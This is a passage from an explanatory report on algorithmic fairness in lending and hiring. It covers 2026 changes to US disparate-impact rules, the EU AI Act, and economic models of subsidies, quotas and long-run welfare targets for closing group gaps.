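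LinkedIn changed how recruiters' attention was distributed, and Meta and the transplant network did the same for advertisements and waiting time. The published evaluations did not examine whether these changes also altered the populations themselves. If LinkedIn's change had done so, for example, more women would match recruiters' searches than before, and would continue to do so if LinkedIn returned to the old ranking.

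### Which corrections the law allows

US law mostly bars employers and lenders from using a separate standard for each group, which is the simplest correction in theory. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits disparate treatment in lending. That prohibition also rules out the unconstrained policy in many models, which holds group B to a higher standard. A lender must start from one standard for everybody, although inputs correlated with race can still produce unequal results.

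The credit law has an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which serve people who would otherwise be refused or get worse terms. For-profit lenders could limit such a programme to people of a particular race or sex until 21 July 2026, when a rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, ended this. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), by NCLC, a consumer group that opposes the rule, argues that the rule's other requirements make for-profit programmes nearly impossible to run. The rule did not change the conditions for non-profit and government programmes.

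The same rule removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the credit law. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases this on the wording of the statute, which, unlike some other civil rights laws, does not refer to the effects of actions. Opponents reply that Congress, regulators and courts have accepted disparate-impact claims in lending for decades. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the statute allows these claims.

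Two lawsuits now challenge the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in federal court in Boston on 29 October 2026.

Other laws still give lenders a reason to search for less discriminatory models. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its regulation on these claims, which would leave courts to decide how to assess them (Lehman, 2026, *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*). Some state laws also cover other kinds of credit. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing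 civil rights protections, including in lending and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

Federal supervision for disparate impact had been lenders' strongest motive to correct their predictors, but it has largely ended. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer considered disparate impact when supervising lenders, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

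The new rule may also make lenders more cautious about searching. Under its official commentary, a lender can break the law by using a neutral-looking input as a stand-in for a protected characteristic to help or harm people on that basis. A lender that chooses a model because it approves more Black applicants might worry about such a claim, even if the model applies one standard to everyone. Some commenters on the draft rule asked the CFPB to clarify whether lenders could still use statistical techniques, such as estimating race, to check their own compliance.

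Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn in use, which can include those for credit scoring, hiring and university admissions. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. This requirement covers the data that a system's own decisions produce, but it doesn't clearly cover applicants who stop trying to qualify. The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and hiring.

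The EU AI Act does not prescribe a fairness criterion or require equal selection rates across groups. Article 10 allows developers of high-risk systems, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. US lenders often have to estimate such data.

### Why long-run effects are hard to measure

An organisation usually replaces a model for all its customers at once, which leaves no comparison group. LinkedIn ran a randomised test, but it could not have revealed a change in candidates' effort. The test lasted three weeks and randomised recruiters, not candidates, so the same woman could appear in searches under both rankings. To measure an effect on training, LinkedIn would have had to apply different rankings to separate labour markets for long enough that people noticed and responded.

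Over longer periods, too many other things change to isolate the effect of fair-lending measures. Rouzer notes that the gap in homeownership between Black and white Americans was 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960, before the fair-lending laws existed. This doesn't mean the laws failed, because incomes, house prices and mortgage markets also changed, and the gap might have been even wider without the laws. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of lenders' model searches, since most of the period came before those searches began.

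Missing group data can make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a bank approves 56 percent of group A and 44 percent of group B, the groups are the same size, and the bank's estimates of race misclassify a random 20 percent of each group. The measured rates are then 53.6 and 46.4 percent, so the gap appears to be about 7 points instead of 12. If the estimates later improve, the gap will seem to grow even if the bank's decisions stay the same. Real errors are not random, because estimates based on surnames and addresses are much more accurate for some people than for others.

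Much of the relevant information is also confidential. Black and colleagues point out that lenders and regulators keep the results of fair-lending examinations secret, which may encourage frankness but prevents outsiders from comparing methods. Lawsuits make more information public, but Chien and colleagues found only 15 US enforcement actions over algorithmic discrimination up to May 2025. Several of these ended in settlements, which can change an algorithm without producing any data on the people it is applied to. Studies such as the hiring-exploration research and the policing simulations avoid some of these obstacles, but they estimate what a different predictor would have done.

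The change in US rules could provide better evidence. Researchers could compare car loans or credit cards in states that still recognise disparate-impact claims with those in states that do not, before and after federal enforcement ended. Mortgages would be easier to study because lenders record race, but the Fair Housing Act still covers them in every state. The comparison would be weaker if national lenders used the same model everywhere. The CFPB also stopped pursuing these cases before its rule took effect, which complicates the before-and-after comparison. Approval rates might respond within months, but changes in how people save, repay debts or prepare to apply for credit would take years, and by then the courts may have struck down the rule.

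## Which interventions move a group to a better equilibrium?

Quotas, equalized odds and searches for less discriminatory models all change the decision-maker's standard. A government can also change what people gain from being selected, change what it costs them to qualify, or give the decision-maker a different objective, such as raising a group's later wealth.

### Paying workers or paying employers

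Coate and Loury compare two subsidies that a government could pay each time a member of group B gets the better job, one to the employer and one to the worker. Neither requires more information than a quota, because the government only has to see who got the job. Paying people directly for becoming qualified would break the stereotype more easily, but Coate and Loury rule this out because it is difficult to monitor how hard someone studies.

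Coate and Loury assume that equal-pay laws fix the wage for each job, so it matters whether employers or workers receive a subsidy. In a textbook market it makes no difference, because wages adjust.

The example where the quota backfired shows the difference. At first 30 percent of group B qualifies, and employers will accept unclear test results only if at least half of the group qualifies. The better job is worth 1 to a worker.

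| Subsidy for each group B worker in the better job | Qualification rate while it lasts | Rate after it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to the worker | 45% | 30% |
| 0.8 to the worker | 54%, then 100% | 80% |
| 1 to the employer | 30% | 30% |
| 2 to the employer | 80% | 80% |
| 8 to the employer | 0% | 30% |

A worker subsidy of 0.5 makes qualifying worth 0.45 instead of 0.30, but employers still reject unclear results, so the gain disappears when the subsidy ends. An employer subsidy of 1 has no effect, because accepting an unclear result loses 1.6 on average. Coate and Loury show that with a continuous score, a small subsidy to workers or employers narrows the qualification gap, but leaves the group close enough to its old equilibrium to return there once the subsidy ends.

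A worker subsidy of 0.8 raises group B's qualification rate to 54 percent, and employers start accepting unclear results. The government can then stop paying, because 80 percent of the next cohort will qualify without the subsidy. If it kept paying, everyone in group B would qualify, and employers would think more highly of group B than of group A.

An employer subsidy between 1.6 and 7 also works in this example, for the same reason that a penalty charge in that range does. If the subsidy is above 7, employers accept even workers who fail the test, so nobody has a reason to qualify.

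A test with only three results makes employer subsidies look safer than they are. Suppose the score is continuous and group A already faces a standard below the one that most encourages effort. If the two groups were equally qualified, the subsidy would lead employers to set an even lower standard for group B. Members of group B would then have less reason to qualify than members of group A, so the groups could not stay equal. Coate and Loury conclude that no employer subsidy can eliminate the stereotype in this case, and that a large one can leave group B less qualified than before. A moderate subsidy might still bring group B close enough to group A's level to reach it after the subsidy ends, as some quotas do.

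A worker subsidy avoids this problem because it strengthens the incentive to qualify at every standard. Employers may still lower their standard for group B, but only because more of its members have qualified. (Paying employers makes more sense where they merely lack data about a group, the case in which Komiyama and Noda recommend temporary hiring subsidies.)

Neither a subsidy to employers nor one to workers helps a group that employers never select, which is the one case in which Coate and Loury prefer a quota. An employer who believes that nobody in the group is qualified will reject all of its members if the subsidy is smaller than the loss on an unqualified worker, and accept all of them if it is larger. Either way, qualifying doesn't change a worker's chances. A quota makes employers accept some members of the group but not all, so qualifying improves a worker's chances if employers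 pick the highest scorers.

Quotas may also work more generally when groups affect each other's prospects. In *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination* (2020), both groups look for jobs in the same labour market, and affirmative action eliminates the discriminatory equilibria.

### When subsidised buyers compete

The effects of subsidies are harder to predict when advertisers bid against each other for people's attention than in Coate and Loury's model, where employers do not bid against each other for workers. *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier, 2022) studies markets in which buyers with limited budgets compete for scarce items such as advertising slots. It shows how a platform can calculate taxes and subsidies that make the market satisfy a fairness constraint, even if the platform doesn't know how much each slot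 is worth to each advertiser.

A subsidy can change prices in ways that hurt those it was meant to help. Suppose a platform subsidises employers to show job advertisements to women. Employers may then bid up the price of reaching women, and an employer that already advertised mainly to women could end up paying more than before. Peysakhovich and colleagues construct cases in which some subsidised buyers are worse off. They also find that requiring each advertiser to reach two groups equally can reduce the total number of advertisements that the disadvantaged group sees. These are worst cases and don't show that subsidies usually fail, but they are a reason to test each subsidy in the market where it would be used.

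### Lowering the cost of qualifying

Some investments, such as tuition at a good school, are visible enough to subsidise directly. Liu and colleagues, in their study of shared and separate rules, prove that lowering a group's investment costs always creates an equilibrium with a higher qualification rate than the old one, even if no rule can identify qualified people perfectly. But the new equilibrium may be unstable, so the group may never reach it.

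The subsidy has to make people more qualified, not just raise their scores. Liu and colleagues give school tuition as an example of the first and preparation for a college entrance exam as an example of the second. They cite a model by Lily Hu and colleagues in which subsidising effort that only raises scores can hurt the disadvantaged group.

Under a shared rule, a cost subsidy for one group can also lower the other group's qualification rate. In the earlier test example, qualified people score above 50 in group A and above 70 in group B, which is better coached. The job is worth 0.5, and group B's costs of qualifying are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In this version, group A is also poorer, so its costs range from 0 to 2. The employer must use one cut-off for both groups and starts at 70.

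| Range of group A's costs | Cut-off the employer settles on | Group A qualified | Group B qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 (no subsidy) | 70 | 15% | 50% |
| 0 to 1 | 70 | 30% | 50% |
| 0 to 0.75 | 50 | 67% | 36% |

The smaller subsidy doubles group A's rate without harming group B. The larger one produces so many qualified people in group A with scores between 50 and 70 that the employer lowers the cut-off to 50. Unqualified members of group B can then pass too, so fewer people in that group bother to qualify. Separate cut-offs for the two groups, where the law allows them, would avoid this conflict.

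If the government ends either subsidy, group A returns to 15 percent, because no better equilibrium exists when costs are this unequal. A worker subsidy can be temporary in Coate and Loury's model because the groups have the same costs and differ only in what employers believe about them. Where poor schools or low incomes make qualifying more expensive, the subsidy has to continue until those conditions change.

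Liu and colleagues found similar effects in simulations with the 2003 US credit scores. They varied the average cost of qualifying for Black borrowers and held it at 0.6 for everyone else. Lowering the cost raised Black borrowers' qualification rate under both shared and separate rules, but large reductions lowered other groups' rates. When the average cost fell below 0.35, Black borrowers' rate began to fall under separate rules, and at 0.30 it moved in a repeating cycle. This is probably because the lender approves nearly everyone when nearly everyone qualifies, so fewer people make the effort to qualify in the next round.

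### A temporary rule for entry-level jobs

A quota may also do more good at the start of a career than later. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2018) models workers who begin in a temporary job market and then move to a permanent one. Firms must hire the same share of each group in the temporary market but can hire whomever they like in the permanent one.

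The two groups have the same spread of natural ability but different reputations. A group's reputation is the share of its members who have recently produced good results in skilled jobs. People from a group with a better reputation get training more cheaply because they have access to more resources.

Firms can see how much training an applicant has, but not whether it made them qualified. To hire the same share of each group, they require less training of applicants from group B, whose members pay more for it. The workers hired from the two groups are equally able, but fewer of those from group B are qualified. Later employers look at each worker's record and keep those who consistently make an effort. As more members of group B build good records, the group's reputation improves and training becomes cheaper for its next generation.

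Suppose 80 percent of group A's hires and 50 percent of group B's are qualified, and qualified workers produce good results 84 percent of the time and unqualified ones 60 percent. Then 79.2 percent of group A's results and 72 percent of group B's are good, so the 30-point qualification gap becomes a 7.2-point performance gap. If the next generation's qualification gap is no larger than 7.2 points, its performance gap will be less than 2 points. Hu and Chen prove that the groups converge in this way to a single stable equilibrium. Firms would then hire equal shares of both groups without the rule, so the government could drop it.

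Without the rule, a firm that demands the same training from everyone will hire fewer people from group B. A group's reputation depends on all its members, including those no firm hires. Suppose there are entry-level jobs for half the population, and group B makes up 30 percent of the population but gets 20 percent of the jobs. If 80 percent of hires from each group do well, 46 percent of group A has a good record, compared with 27 percent of group B. Group B's worse reputation keeps training more expensive for its members, although its hires perform just as well as group A's.

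Hu and Chen also find that when firms want more skilled workers than they can get, the equal outcome makes some members of group B better off and nobody in group A worse off. They argue that group A workers who lose a temporary entry-level job to the quota would not have kept a skilled job in the permanent market. But those workers would still lose the wage from the temporary job.

Several assumptions keep this quota from weakening effort as much as Coate and Loury's can. Firms observe training directly, so they never hire anyone without it. The number of entry-level jobs is fixed, so firms cannot comply by accepting everybody. And a worker needs a good record to earn a skilled wage later, when no quota applies. The quota does reduce effort among able members of group B who would have trained enough to meet a common standard, because they now need only meet a lower one. In the model, the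 group's improved reputation makes up for this over time.

The proof also requires that a gap in reputation not produce a larger gap in qualifications. If each point of performance gap led to five points of qualification gap in the next generation, the 7.2-point performance gap above would become a 36-point qualification gap, and the groups would move apart. Hu and Chen do not measure how strong this link is in any real labour market, so their model suggests where a temporary quota might work but cannot establish that it would.

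### Aiming at later outcomes

Liu and colleagues suggest in their paper on delayed impact that a decision-maker could also pursue a group's later welfare directly, without a rule about selection rates or error rates. For example, a bank would choose the lending policy that most raises group B's average credit score, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up.

In the earlier example with five levels of risk, the unconstrained bank lends to 20 percent of group B. It earns 10 per 100 applicants, and the group's average score rises by 10.5 points. With a budget of 5, the bank could also lend to half of the applicants with a 70 percent chance of repaying, bringing the rise to 11.25 points. With a budget of 10, it could lend to all of them and bring the rise to 12 points, the most any budget could achieve. The policy also doesn't involve group A, so the bank has no reason to make group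 A worse off.

Requiring equal outcomes is riskier. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) limits the gap between two groups' average scores after a bank lends. Suppose the averages start out equal, with half of group A having a 90 percent chance of repaying and half a 40 percent chance, while everyone in group B has a 65 percent chance. Lending to the safer half of group A would raise that group's average by 26 points, but a loan would slightly lower the expected score of anyone in group B. If the bank has to keep the averages equal, its best option is to lend to nobody and forgo all its profit. Jabbari and Wang prove that the loss can be almost this large even when the two groups' scores have nearly identical distributions.

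The cost can be much lower over many rounds of lending. On average, a loan to someone with a 70 percent chance of repaying helps the borrower but loses the bank 0.5. If two such loans raised the borrower's chance to 90 percent, the bank would earn 0.5 on each later loan and be 8 ahead after 20 loans in total. Jabbari and Wang prove that simple policies that invest in people this way can eliminate the gap in the long run at a low total cost. They assume that scores change only through lending, so in their model a recession or an illness cannot undo the investment.

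### Guarantees based on past outcomes

These methods require the bank to know how a loan affects a borrower's later circumstances. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) instead uses records of what happened to people after an earlier model's predictions, such as their savings two years later. The user chooses a requirement and an acceptable risk of violating it. For example, the requirement might be that a new model must not leave either group worse off than the old one did.

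The algorithm trains a candidate model on part of the data and uses the rest to estimate the candidate's effects, giving more weight to past decisions that the candidate would make more often than the old model did. If the old model approved a certain kind of applicant 20 percent of the time and the candidate would approve them 60 percent of the time, each of those past approvals counts three times. The algorithm then calculates a cautious estimate of the harm to each group. If the candidate fails this check, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

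Weber and colleagues tested the method on data about young people leaving US foster care. The classifiers predicted who would find a full-time job, and were required not to reduce average well-being for either Black or white youth. They allowed a 10 percent risk of violating this requirement for each group, but in 500 trials their algorithm never returned a model that violated it. Methods that enforce criteria such as demographic parity or equal opportunity always violated it for Black youth in the main experiment, and often for white youth too.

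The new algorithm's protection reduced accuracy somewhat and required more data. With 1,000 training examples, its models were 83 percent accurate, while competing models exceeded 90 percent. This gap shrank as the amount of data grew. With about 4,100 examples, the algorithm returned a model 91 percent of the time.

Weber and colleagues used real foster-care records, but they generated the measure of later well-being from a formula in which a favourable prediction directly raises a person's well-being. The experiment therefore tests the statistical guarantee and provides little evidence about what helps young people leaving care. The requirement protects each group from decline but does not close the gap between them.

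In practice, the guarantee also requires the old model to have made some decisions at random, to avoid the problem of selective labels. And a given decision must affect people in the same way whichever model makes it, which excludes changes in effort of the kind that Coate and Loury study.

### A simulated lender with a wealth target

The lending simulator in *Simulating Eutopia* compares the two kinds of objective over a much longer period. It starts with 12,000 men and 12,000 women based on a US income dataset, in which men are wealthier on average. Borrowers who repay become wealthier and earn the lender interest. If a borrower defaults, the lender loses the loan but their wealth stays the same. People apply more often if their group is wealthier or has recently received more approvals.

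The researchers trained lenders to maximise profit plus a fairness term, whose weight rose while the fairness goal was unmet and fell once it was met. The goal was equal true positive rates for some lenders and equal average wealth for others. The table shows averages over ten runs for lenders whose training accounted for how applicants respond to their decisions.

| Lender's objective | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth gain ÷ women's |
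|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.5 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Profit, with a penalty on the gap in true positive rates | 7.4 | 1,087 | 4.0 |
| Profit, with a penalty on the wealth gap | 4.9 | 47 | 1.05 |

The second lender soon approved creditworthy men and women at equal rates. Its weight on fairness then fell, and it behaved much like a lender whose only goal was profit. Men started out wealthier and so applied more often. They eventually made four times as many applications as women and received four times as many loans per person. The true positive rate covers only applicants, so it did not reflect this gap. The lender with the wealth target could not meet its goal while the gap remained, so it kept adjusting. It also gave almost everyone at least one loan.

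Success depended on how the wealth target was defined. A lender that aimed to maximise the wealth of the worse-off group ended with a gap of 3,082, because women gained about ten times as much as men. One that aimed to maximise the sum of the two groups' average wealth ended with a gap of 1,956. Lenders with the corresponding targets for true positive rates had smaller wealth gaps, although their results varied widely between runs. The training method also mattered, as the lender with a penalty on the wealth gap ended with an average gap of 745 and a profit of only 0.4 million when it was trained with a standard method that ignored applicants' responses.

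The simulated world also favours generous lending. Borrowers lose nothing when they default, so extra loans cannot harm them, which removes the danger that Liu and colleagues identified. Each person's chance of default is also fixed, so the qualification gap cannot change. The wealth gap closes because the lender distributes loans differently. The researchers did not test what would happen if the lender returned to maximising profit.

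### Objections to long-run remedies

An outcome target can fail if the prediction behind it is wrong. In the example with five levels of risk, the bank lends to 40 percent of group B because it believes that a default lowers a borrower's score by 150 points. If the true figure were 300, the bank would give up all its profit from group B without raising the group's average score, while the unconstrained policy would raise it by 7.5 points. Testing a policy on a small scale first would reduce this risk, but the results could take years.

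Long-run goals are also harder to audit. A regulator can compare approval rates within weeks, but checking a wealth target would take years. A lender's influence would be hard to isolate, so it could blame the economy for missing its target or meet it by luck. The regulator would also need more than one measure, since Valdrighi and colleagues show that a decision-maker's accuracy can improve because people have become less qualified.

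The worker subsidy that succeeded, 0.8 per worker, would go to about 16 of every 100 group B workers in its first year and cost the government a total of 13. If profits are in the same currency, employers would then earn 132 a year from those workers instead of 18, so a small levy on employers could repay the government. No single employer would fund the subsidy voluntarily, because its competitors would share the benefit. The subsidy would also have to be large enough. A subsidy of 0.6 would raise the qualification rate to 48 percent, just short of the level at which employers change their behaviour, and the gain would last only as long as the payments.

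The most serious objection is that people deserve fair treatment now, whatever the eventual equilibrium. If a bank refuses a good borrower to keep two groups' averages equal, that borrower gains nothing from greater equality 20 years later. Hu and Chen acknowledge that employment may be unfair to both individuals and groups before their equal outcome is reached. They still defend lasting equality as worth pursuing, but the people treated unfairly in the meantime may not live to benefit from it.

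A decision-maker can partly meet this objection by limiting how it may treat people today while it pursues a long-run goal. Weber and colleagues explain how to require a model to satisfy both their guarantees and ordinary fairness criteria, but they have not tested the combination. Adding requirements makes the algorithm more likely to find no acceptable model. If it finds none, someone must decide whether to relax the protection for today's applicants or the goal for later ones.
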